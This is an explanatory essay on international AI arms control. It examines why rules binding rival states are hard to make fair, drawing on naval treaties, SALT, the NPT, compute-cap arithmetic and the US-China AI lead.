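# Why AI rules that bind every state are hard to make fair to rivals

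## What is a universal AI framework, and what would it have to bind?

In February 2026, 85 states attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, to discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence (AI). Thirty-five signed its non-binding declaration that week, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The United States and China attended but did not sign.

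*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre, calls those two the world's major military and AI powers, so rules that exclude them would miss much of what the rules are meant to govern. A universal framework would be a set of AI rules open to all states and binding on all of them, including rivals. No such framework exists. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, lists four existing approaches: binding law in the European Union, voluntary pledges by companies in the United States, state control in China, and a loose set of international principles and summit declarations that give governments a common vocabulary but do not bind them.

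### Three meanings of "universal"

"Universal" can mean that every state is a member, that the rules cover every use of AI (civilian and military), or that every member has the same duties. An agreement can have any one of these without the others.

A framework made through the United Nations would include every state almost by default. In July 2026 UN members met in Geneva for what the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes as their first meeting dedicated to governing AI. Four months later a General Assembly committee, in which every member has a vote, passed a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. But CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution expressly excludes military uses.

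For a state with a rival, the number of countries in an AI framework matters less than whether the rival is one of them. A framework's name is a poor guide to its membership. Twenty-nine countries signed the treaty behind the body described in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), but the United States did not, as the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) points out. Eighty-six countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a statement from a summit in New Delhi, but The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* notes that it contains no binding commitments.

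An agreement can cover all uses of AI and still have few members. If just the United States and China agreed to cap the largest AI training runs, regardless of who ordered them or why, the cap would apply to both civilian and military work but bind only two states.

A framework can give its members equal duties when only some states join and it covers only some uses of AI. The A Coruña declaration makes the same invitations to every state that endorses it, and deals only with military AI. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsing states. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its members have unequal duties. Five may keep nuclear weapons for the time being and must negotiate with the rest on disarmament, while the others promise never to acquire any. In October 2026, 150 states voted in a UN committee to call on the nuclear-weapon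 states to "fully implement their obligations". China and Russia voted against, and the United States and France abstained, according to Jiji Press's *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

A rule can impose different duties on different states even when its wording is the same for all. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The demand reads the same for Costa Rica as for Russia, but only nuclear-armed states have such systems to control. None of those states voted in favour (RSIS, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit*, 2026).

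### Agreements between potential enemies

States that expect to remain rivals have agreed to limits before, mostly on nuclear weapons. This is called arms control, which means cooperation between potential enemies to limit weapons, their use or the risk of war. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin gave the idea its standard form in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argue that a state's military relation with its enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). Both sides gain if they avoid a war that neither wants, lower the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limit a war if one starts. Under New START, for example, the United States and Russia each accepted a cap on nuclear warheads because the other did, and each kept enough to destroy the other. The treaty expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, *AI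 Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, 2026).

Arms control differs from disarmament in that it can even let states build more of some weapon, if the increase makes war less likely in a crisis (Larsen, 2002, *An Introduction to Arms Control*). Schelling and Halperin thought that its aims and those of national military strategy "should be substantially the same". Donald Brennan, who edited another of the field's founding books in 1961, held that an agreement should reduce the hazards of present arms policies by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce. A rule on AI could pass that test for the world as a whole but fail it for one state, and that state would still be asked to sign.

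Rivals need such agreements, and struggle to reach them, because of what political scientists call the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined this as the problem that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain wanted a navy large enough to protect its shipping lanes, but any navy that could do so could also raid Germany's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet of its own, the British saw it as an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right that the fleet was directed against Britain, but overlooked how threatening their own navy looked to Germany. AI can produce the same effect, since a model that finds flaws in a country's software so that engineers can repair them will also find flaws in a rival's software.

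### Limits on use, limits on development, and duties to disclose

Lamberth and Scharre sort arms control agreements by the stage at which they apply. Some stop a technology from spreading, others ban or cap a weapon, and others govern only how armies use it in war. For AI, the practical choice is between limits on use, limits on development, and duties to disclose or notify.

A limit on use lets a state build a system but forbids some ways of using it. The General Assembly's demand for human control over nuclear command is an example. Such limits have a mixed record, and the least successful are rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others. Maritime law before the First World War required a submarine to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany tried at first to comply, but found that this exposed its submarines even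 to lightly armed merchant ships. The ban on blinding lasers has held better. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but does not limit laser power, so its drafters did not have to guess how the technology would develop. But blinding lasers never had much military value, and Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with such weapons.

A limit on development bars a state from making or possessing a technology, or caps how much of it the state may make or possess. The most concrete proposals for AI restrict compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models, or the number of operations they perform. Companies train frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, on thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, which makes training hard to hide and possible to restrict. Once trained, a model needs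 far less compute to run, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it. Lamberth and Scharre therefore regard training as the most effective point of control. However, a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as training methods improve. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, a training run just under the cap would, three years later, match the performance that once took sixteen times as much compute. Language models may not improve at the same rate, but any cap on the number of operations would need regular revision, and rivals would have to negotiate each change.

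Duties to disclose or notify require a state to tell others what its policies are, that it plans a test, or that an incident was accidental, without restricting the weapon or its use. Diplomats call the voluntary versions confidence-building measures. Fujimoto and Benz distinguish these from traditional arms control because they reduce risk through transparency and cooperation rather than agreed limits or reductions. The A Coruña declaration, REAIM (2026), includes several. It invites states to share their methods of legal review and risk assessment "where consistent with national security", and to consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. Each state judges for itself what its security allows, so a government that wishes to reveal nothing can endorse the paragraph in good conscience. A real duty to disclose would remove that discretion, and the state would lose some secrecy but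 would not directly lose any capability.

### Promises, checks and penalties

Any of these rules can be a binding commitment or a political one. A binding commitment creates an obligation under international law, usually through a treaty that a state signs and then ratifies at home. A political commitment is a public promise without legal force, as in summit declarations and most General Assembly resolutions. At talks in Geneva in November 2026 on autonomous weapons, states agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). These weapons select and attack targets without further human action once someone switches them on.

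Lamberth and Scharre read the record as showing that legal form matters less than the effort spent on it would suggest. States have broken treaties, especially in wartime. Yet the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement that restricts missile exports, has had some success, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union held back on deploying anti-satellite weapons without any formal agreement. Restraint depended mainly on reciprocity, with each side expecting the other to answer a breach in kind. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas, they explicitly declared that it would cease to bind if any one country broke it. James Morrow studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other.

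Governments still treat political texts as important. The United States voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, which passed by 167 votes to 5 and did little more than convene three days of informal talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's complaint that the resolution risked becoming a first step towards global governance. That worry is reasonable for a state that opposes global governance, because arms control tends to build on earlier arms control. The campaign against landmines, for example, probably made the later ban on cluster munitions possible.

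Verification, the methods by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, is separate from enforcement, which penalizes a party for breaking it. Larsen notes that arms control does not always need a formal treaty, inspections or a means of compelling compliance, though during the Cold War much of the public came to expect all three in every arms agreement. Inspectors check compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, though members must be open about destroying their stocks. Under SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement limiting strategic arms, each side relied on its own intelligence services.

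Enforcement has fewer variants because, as Jervis stresses, no authority above states can make and enforce international law. The injured state usually has to enforce an agreement itself, most often by dropping its own restraint. It can do so only if it learns of the breach, and its response helps only if it comes before the damage is done. An agreement with excellent verification can therefore still fail to protect a state that would learn of a breach too late.

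### Why AI is harder to fence off than missiles

A ballistic missile has few buyers apart from armed forces, and it leaves physical evidence. The treaty that eliminated intermediate-range nuclear missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz recount. With AI, the difference between a permitted and a forbidden system may lie entirely in software, and a "smart" weapon can look just like a "dumb" one.

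AI is also dual-use, meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Many technologies are, but in AI the two uses share almost every input. The chips that train a commercial chatbot can train a model for military planning. General-purpose models acquire abilities relevant to cyber, chemical and biological attack as part of their general competence, whether or not anyone intended it. Private firms employ most of the engineers who build these systems and own most of the models and chips, and defence contractors have partnered with AI companies to bring frontier models into military tools. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, contrast this with the nuclear case, where governments led the development, the weapons needed large physical plants, and the technology evolved over decades. A government that signed a limit on AI development would be making a promise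 about how its companies will behave, and would need domestic law to keep it.

If a framework covered only civilian AI, armies could still use whatever companies build. Limiting it to military AI wouldn't stop companies from developing what armies will want next. Covering both would mean regulating a large part of the commercial economy for the sake of a military agreement. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization".

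They still see some hope. States of that era wrote rules for submarines, aircraft and poison gas without outlawing engines or chemistry. Where those rules failed, they failed because of how the weapons worked in battle, not because it was hard to define a submarine. One way around the software problem is to regulate what an outsider can see. Several Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile because a limit on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. States worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could likewise ban all small armed drones, whatever code they run.

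That helps with physical weapons but not with a model in a data centre, for which the closer precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Like AI, biology is mostly dual-use, private industry does much of the work, and the ability to do it has spread around the world. Decades of negotiation have not produced a formal verification system for the convention, and Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be harder to verify.

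## What would make an AI rule fair to rival states?

Even if inspectors could check an AI agreement perfectly, two rivals would still have to settle how much each gives up, and agreeing to treat both "the same" would not settle it. In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), the political scientist Tannenwald separates complaints about distribution (who gets the benefits and bears the burdens) from complaints about procedure (such as whom the inspectors visit and which breaches are penalized). States argue about both, but distribution usually comes first, because several incompatible rules can all be called equal.

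### A leader with 100 units and a follower with 15

In an invented example, the leader (the state with the most capable AI) has 100 units of compute, and the follower (the state closest behind it) has 15. The gap between them is 85 units, and the ratio is about 6.7 to 1.

An equal ceiling sets the same maximum for every state. At 50 units, the leader would lose half its compute, while the follower would lose nothing and could more than triple its compute before reaching the limit. At 150 units, neither side would have to cut its compute today.

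A freeze locks in the compute ratio of 6.7 to 1, which suits a leader whose rival was catching up. A follower that was falling behind may also want a freeze. If both sides had been doubling their compute every year, the gap between them would have doubled to 170 units in twelve months without one.

If a leading state has 100 units of compute and a follower has 15, cutting both by 50% leaves them with 50 and 7.5. The ratio stays the same, but the gap halves from 85 units to 42.5. If each doubling of compute adds a similar step in capability, this doesn't help the follower, because the leader is as far ahead as before. It does help if the danger lies in how many more AI agents the leader can run at once, because that margin also halves.

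An equal absolute cut takes the same number of units from each state. If the leader has 100 and the follower has 15, a cut of 10 each leaves them with 90 and 5. The gap is still 85, but the ratio rises to 18 to 1. A cut of 15 each would leave the follower with nothing.

Duties scaled to capacity are heavier for states that have more, as an income tax is for people who earn more. If every state gave up half of whatever it held above 20 units, the leader would drop to 60 and the follower would keep its 15. A treaty could also scale duties without cuts, by sending inspectors only to states above some threshold. Either way, the leader would complain that it was being penalized for its success.

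| Rule | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 85 |
| Common ceiling of 50 | 50 | 15, free to grow to 50 | 3.3 to 1, possibly falling to 1 to 1 | 35, possibly falling to 0 |
| Freeze | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 85 |
| Cut of 50% each | 50 | 7.5 | 6.7 to 1 | 42.5 |
| Cut of 10 units each | 90 | 5 | 18 to 1 | 85 |
| Half of everything above 20 units | 60 | 15 | 4 to 1 | 45 |

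A follower's negotiators would first propose the ceiling, while a leader's would first propose the freeze or the cut of 10 units. Both could truthfully say that their proposal applied one rule to every state.

Under equal security, a rule is fair if each state can still defend itself, whatever its holdings. Suppose, again inventing the number, that a state can protect its networks as long as it has a tenth of its attacker's compute. The follower is then safe with 15 units against 100, and the leader is safe too. If each gives up 10 units, the follower has 5 but needs 9, so an equal cut has left it unable to defend itself. If defence instead takes a third of the attacker's compute, the follower was never safe, and equal security would require the leader to come down to 45 units or the follower to rise to about 33. Nobody knows the real fraction, and it would change with every new method of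 attack or defence. Equal security probably comes closest to what governments want from a treaty, but it is also the standard they can most easily manipulate, since each side supplies its own estimate of the danger.

The last standard is an equal say in writing the rule. Under a consensus rule, a decision fails if any one party objects. This gives every state the same power to block, which is most useful to a state that is happy with no agreement. Voting removes the veto, but the states that lose the vote can refuse to join. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, recommend voting for autonomous weapons, on the model of the cluster munitions talks that began in 2007. Those talks allowed voting, set a two-year deadline, and produced a convention that 111 states signed. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and Russia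 and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions against each other. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention still made using them more damaging to a state's reputation. That may be so, but a state worried about a rival's AI needs that rival to join the agreement, and a rival will not join a treaty it was outvoted on.

An equal place in negotiations also gives a state less influence if someone else has written the first draft, as the naval powers found at the Washington naval conference in 1921.

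### Why Japan accepted three tons for every five

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Naval Conference with a finished plan. The powers would build no capital ships (the largest warships, chiefly battleships) for ten years and would scrap those under construction. The United States, Britain and Japan would hold total capital-ship tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6. 1914-1918-online describes the proposal as an "anchor" that set the terms for everything after it. The 1922 treaty adopted the ratio, usually written 5:5:3, and allowed France and Italy each about a third of the American tonnage.

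The United States and Britain argued that they needed larger fleets because they had two oceans to cover. Japan used geography to argue the opposite. The Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)* records that Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, announced that Japan thought it "only fair" to have slightly more than 60 percent because of its position. According to EBSCO, he and the ambassador Shidehara Kijūrō would accept 60 percent if they won concessions elsewhere, but their delegation's senior naval adviser, Katō Hiroharu, held out for 70. The US Navy would have preferred to allow Japan 50.

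Katō Tomosaburō prevailed, for reasons that had little to do with whether 60 was the right number. He was concerned about relations with the United States and about the state's finances, which an arms race would have strained. In return, Britain and the United States agreed to limit the fortification of their forward bases in the western Pacific. Without fortified bases there, their fleets would struggle to fight near Japan early in a war. Hughes conceded this readily because he believed that Congress would never pay for such bases in peacetime. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the trade left Japan dominant in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. The unequal ceiling and the limit on bases together produced nearly equal security, at least in the waters Japan cared about most.

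By 1934 Japan wanted equal numbers as well. Its delegates in London argued that a smaller navy hurt the nation's prestige. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, replied by comparing the American army with the Japanese one. Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, tried to find out what lay behind the demand by proposing a compromise. Office of the Historian's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* describes it as a treaty whose preamble would recognise the equal sovereign rights of all parties, while its articles kept the fleets at their existing levels. Newspapers soon reported that Japan had turned it down. If Japan's only complaint had been about prestige, the preamble should have at least partly satisfied it.

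At the next conference, in December 1935, Admiral Nagano Osami argued that no navy could risk being smaller than any other. Waikato Times' *Naval Conference* (1935) reported the dispute as one between Japan's principle of equality of armaments and Britain's principle of equality of security. Japan proposed a "common upper limit", the equal ceiling from the example above. Larger navies would scrap or sink ships to get down to it, and smaller ones could build up to it.

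The United States answered on 15 January 1936 with an argument against equal numbers. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, defined equal security as "superiority of defense in each country's own waters". He said that this depended on much besides ships, including air forces, fortifications, coastlines, distance from other powers and the position of overseas possessions. A country that was naturally hard to attack would, with an equal fleet, have far more than it needed for defence. "Equal armaments do not insure equal security", he told the conference. The United States offered a proportional reduction for all, which would have preserved the ratio. Each state had therefore proposed the kind of equality that suited it, since the ceiling came from the state with the smaller fleet and the percentage cut came from a state with a larger one.

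Davis's argument was sound, but it did not decide the American position. He said that his delegation had been willing to consider any evidence that the existing strengths were unfair. But under his instructions, which the Office of the Historian has published, the United States could "in no case" accept a treaty that let Japan "achieve or approach parity", so no evidence about security could have changed its position. Davis also held that the existing fleets gave equal security "as nearly as is humanly possible". Japan disagreed, and no third party had the standing to judge. The Japanese delegates walked out the same day. The historian Stephen Pelz, cited by the U.S. Naval Institute, judged that the conference's failure marked the start of a naval race.

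### Choosing what to count

A rule can be equal only in something that negotiators have agreed to count, and each side would rather count what the other side has. Winston Churchill, then Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, illustrated this with a fable in a speech to his constituents on 24 October 1928. International Churchill Society's *August 24, 1928* (1928), whose title has the month wrong, gives the text. The animals in a zoo hold a disarmament conference. The rhinoceros calls teeth barbarous and wants them banned, but wants to keep horns, which it says are mainly defensive. The buffalo, the stag and the porcupine agree. The lion and the tiger defend teeth and claws as honourable, ancient weapons. The bear then proposes banning both teeth and horns and allowing only hugs when animals quarrel, which panics the turkey. The animals grow angry with one another, and the keepers have to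 lead them back to their cages.

Churchill was not a neutral observer, since he told the story while defending an Anglo-French agreement to stop criticising each other's armaments. But the habit he mocked is easy to find in real negotiations. Davis met the same difficulty in 1936, when he denied that anyone could separate offensive from defensive ships, because the difference depended on how a navy used them. A state with most of the world's data centres could likewise easily describe swarms of armed drones as barbarous and large training runs as mainly defensive. A state with many drone factories and few advanced chips would take the opposite view, and there is no authority above rival states to settle the dispute.

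SALT I, the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, shows the problem in numbers. It combined a treaty limiting missile defences with the Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles. A letter to President Nixon from the Department of State (1972) put the land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,618 for the Soviet Union, counting those under construction. Adding 656 American and 740 Soviet launchers on submarines gives totals of 1,710 and about 2,358. The United States could increase its submarine launchers to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by retiring an older launcher for each new one.

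On that count the United States had accepted a deficit of more than a quarter. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the United States had not increased its deployed missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, so the freeze stopped the side that was adding missiles. The United States also led in long-range bombers, which the agreement did not cover. It was fitting single missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the agreement allowed this to continue as modernisation, so a count of warheads would have put the Americans ahead.

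The Soviet side did not feel it had won. In NTI's *SALT I*, which reproduces the agreement and the statements made alongside it, the Soviet negotiator Vladimir Semenov said that the higher Soviet limit on submarines "only partially compensates" for a strategic imbalance. He pointed to American submarine bases abroad and to the submarines of America's allies. The American delegation rejected his reasoning twice. Each government could therefore argue from its own count that it was the one making the sacrifice.

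The number of launchers mattered most in Washington. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the agreement, proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior" to the Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. The amendment sounded impossible to oppose, and the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009), thinks Jackson intended it to be. It would give Jackson leverage over the next negotiation and a position from which to judge the result.

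Jackson's definition of equality kept changing. On 3 August he asked for the two sides to have equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. Eight days later he wanted equal launchers "taking into account of throw-weight", the payload a missile can carry, where the Soviet Union was strong. By 7 September he was including bombers, where the United States was strong. The administration had told Congress that American technology made up for the difference in numbers. Jackson's answer, in a Baltimore Sun editorial that the Congressional Record (1972) reprinted, was "You cannot freeze technology". The Pentagon disagreed with him about the agreement but seems to have agreed on that point. Since the agreement ruled out superiority in numbers, a spokesman said that week, "we are recommending technological superiority".

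A limit on compute, which inspectors can count, would likewise push rivals to compete on training methods. Inspectors cannot easily measure these methods, and one side may be much better at them.

American negotiators got the equal numbers Jackson wanted a little over two years later. In November 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a limit of 2,400 missiles and bombers each, as Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records. The preamble of the resulting treaty, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, invokes "the principle of equality and equal security", treating two standards that had conflicted as one. Jackson still judged the treaty badly deficient. American-Russian agreements nevertheless kept equal ceilings until New START, which allowed each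 side 1,550 deployed warheads, expired. The dispute over what to count also continued. When Russia suspended its participation in 2023, Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* notes, one of the reasons it gave was the nuclear weapons of Britain and France, a version of the complaint Semenov had made half a century earlier.

### Two classes of member

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) imposes unequal duties because it exempts five nuclear powers from its ban on nuclear weapons. Nearly every state joined anyway, and Tannenwald's explanation is that states will accept an unequal rule if it has a principled basis. In the NPT, that basis was a bargain. The states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in exchange the five promised to pursue disarmament in good faith and every state kept a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The inequality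 was tolerable because it was supposed to end. Poorer states now make claims to AI comparable to the right to peaceful nuclear technology.

Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have concluded that the five recognized nuclear powers will not keep their promise to disarm. As Tannenwald puts it, a regime meant to transform the world now manages the status quo in the interests of the nuclear powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not build them, but no institution checks that the five are disarming. Inspection is compulsory for states without the weapons and voluntary for the five, which open only a tiny fraction of their plants. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, bind all their members to the same bans. Supporters of the NPT later asked non-nuclear states to give up enriching uranium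 as well, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. Many of those states saw this as a second sacrifice, since at least eighteen countries, most of them rich, were already enriching. Egypt's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that his region had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized".

Exceptions did more damage. India never joined the NPT, which it called discriminatory, and built its own weapons. The United States still agreed in 2005 to sell it civilian nuclear technology, and in 2008 the group of states that controls nuclear exports waived its rules to permit the trade. Indian leaders saw the deal as correcting an old injustice. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. Partly in response, it blocked talks on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons. It could do this alone because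 the forum in Geneva works by consensus.

An AI treaty that let today's leaders keep their most capable models and barred others from building any would repeat the structure of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It would need an equally good reason for the inequality and a more believable account of when the inequality would end. The leader's closest rival would be the hardest to persuade. The NPT recognised all five states that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1967, so the main rivals of the time shared the same privileged status.

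### Does fairness matter, or only interest?

Realists in political science would not be surprised by any of this. They hold that states want power and wealth, and call a rule fair when it delivers them. Each naval power found a principle that suited its fleet, and Jackson found three versions of equality in five weeks. Conservative critics of arms control apply the same reasoning to the NPT. They argue that India, Iran and North Korea would have sought the bomb whatever the nuclear powers did about disarmament, and one critic dismissed the charge of unfairness as "a cynical rationalization". Christopher Ford, a prominent critic, refers to the treaty's "supposed unfairness" in an essay for the Hudson Institute. Tannenwald concedes two points that support the realist view. Weaker states appeal to fairness more often than strong ones, as a realist would expect, and the NPT has survived decades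 of complaint.

In a commentary on the Hiroshima Report (2013), which scores states on how well they keep their nuclear commitments, the German political scientist Harald Müller points out that half a dozen disciplines, from brain research to child psychology and experimental economics, have found that justice matters to people. Most of that research is about individuals rather than foreign ministries, but individuals decide whether a treaty survives at home. The Nixon administration had a respectable strategic case for the unequal totals in SALT I, but a majority of senators still found it easier to vote for equal ones. If the state leading in AI signed an agreement to give up 50 units while its rival gave up none, it would face the same kind of vote.

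Tannenwald's evidence suggests that complaints about the NPT are more than cover for weapons programmes, since states that don't want weapons make them constantly. Many of these states support the treaty but refuse stronger inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of nuclear fuel. By her account, they refuse because these measures would add to an unfair burden, not because they doubt the measures would work. She admits that self-interest also plays a part. In 2013, for example, South Korea protested that the United States let Japan enrich uranium but would not let South Korea do so, and it also wanted to export reactors and fuel. An outsider cannot tell how much of that protest came from a sense of unfairness and how much from commercial interest, and perhaps the South Koreans could not have either.

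The stronger claim, that treaties seen as unfair do not last, fits the record only in part. Japan left the naval treaties, but it had earlier accepted the same ratio when the accompanying terms were good, and an offer of equal status without an equal fleet did not keep it in. The NPT has outlived most of the arms agreements that gave the superpowers equal numbers. Its history better supports the claim that members who resent a treaty comply with it but refuse to improve it. Nuclear technology changed slowly enough for the NPT to survive that refusal. A cap on AI compute needs regular revision, so a rival could make it ineffective by declining to renegotiate, without breaking any of its terms.

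## Why does the same rule cost one state more than another?

The two states in the compute example above differed only in how many units they held. Real rivals also differ in how far ahead they are, what they build AI from, what they need it for in a war, and how likely they are to keep a promise. These differences do not all favour the same state, so a government can gain from one clause of an agreement and lose badly from another.

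### How long is the American lead?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. Every frontier model on that index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The data end in December 2025. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes the same seven-month lag to work out how states might join, and later leave, a treaty that caps training compute.

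Other 2026 estimates of the lag range from four to nine months. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, compared closed models with leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the Chinese models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

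Then the gap seems to have widened again. In July, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index. By September it was ninth, behind new American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article also gives an estimate that the lag could reach nine months, but notes that recent changes to the index pushed Chinese models down slightly.

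Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the best American model was just 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one. This small lead is compatible with a lag of several months, because a test that all strong models get almost everything right on will show little difference between them. The lag matters more for a treaty, since it is roughly how long American companies could stop work before Chinese ones caught up.

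Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead. Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and describes asking people in Washington how big a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian thinks the obstacle is more psychological than technical. If no lead is ever large enough, any limit on development is a sacrifice for the United States, even one that leaves China months behind. A freeze would worry China because it would make permanent a gap that has at times been only four months.

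China might need longer than seven months to catch up with a rival that had stopped. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Several leading Chinese labs deny relying on it. If the agencies are right, part of China's progress depends on having a better American model to copy, and that part would slow down when the American models stopped improving.

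### Chips, power, people and open models

China's biggest shortage is of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its export controls. Anthropic wrote the paper to argue for tighter controls, which it believes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it has an interest in that conclusion because it competes with Chinese labs.

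Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objected to the claim that an army can field a new AI capability within weeks, though he did not dispute the chip figures. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He also notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, a seven-month lead in the best models is worth much less than Anthropic thinks, and a state that gives up part of that lead in a treaty loses much less too.

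Ding is probably more right about armies than about hacking. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Finding flaws in software requires no new factories and little retraining of soldiers, so a state months behind in that skill could be exposed for those months. Ding also accepts that AI may spread faster than earlier technologies did.

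Electricity is the input where China looks strongest, since it generates about twice as much as the United States. But Qian points out that industry consumes almost two-thirds of China's power and that electricity cannot make up for missing chips and memory. Electricity does help China run less efficient chips. A treaty that capped the power data centres draw would therefore restrict China more than one that capped the number of operations, because Chinese chips would need more power to do the same work.

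Talent has mostly flowed towards the United States. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known labs, had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of that year. A compute cap would encourage competition over training methods, and the United States would start with more of the people who invent them. Those researchers would also have more computing power for experiments, unless the treaty limited that as well.

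Some states have few chips and few researchers, and rely on models that others publish. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's index. A ministry or company with no lab of its own can download an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on its own machines. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and they attract foreign businesses, including American ones, because they are cheap. The search company Perplexity, for example, has offered its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

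### Chip controls: a handicap already in force

The United States has limited China's compute since October 2022 without a treaty, by restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The law firm Kelley Drye described the December 2024 round of controls as designed to impair China's ability to make chips with significant military uses, including in advanced weapons.

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent them. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of American chips, and some sold computing time to customers in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that these countries joined the world's top ten importers of AI chips.

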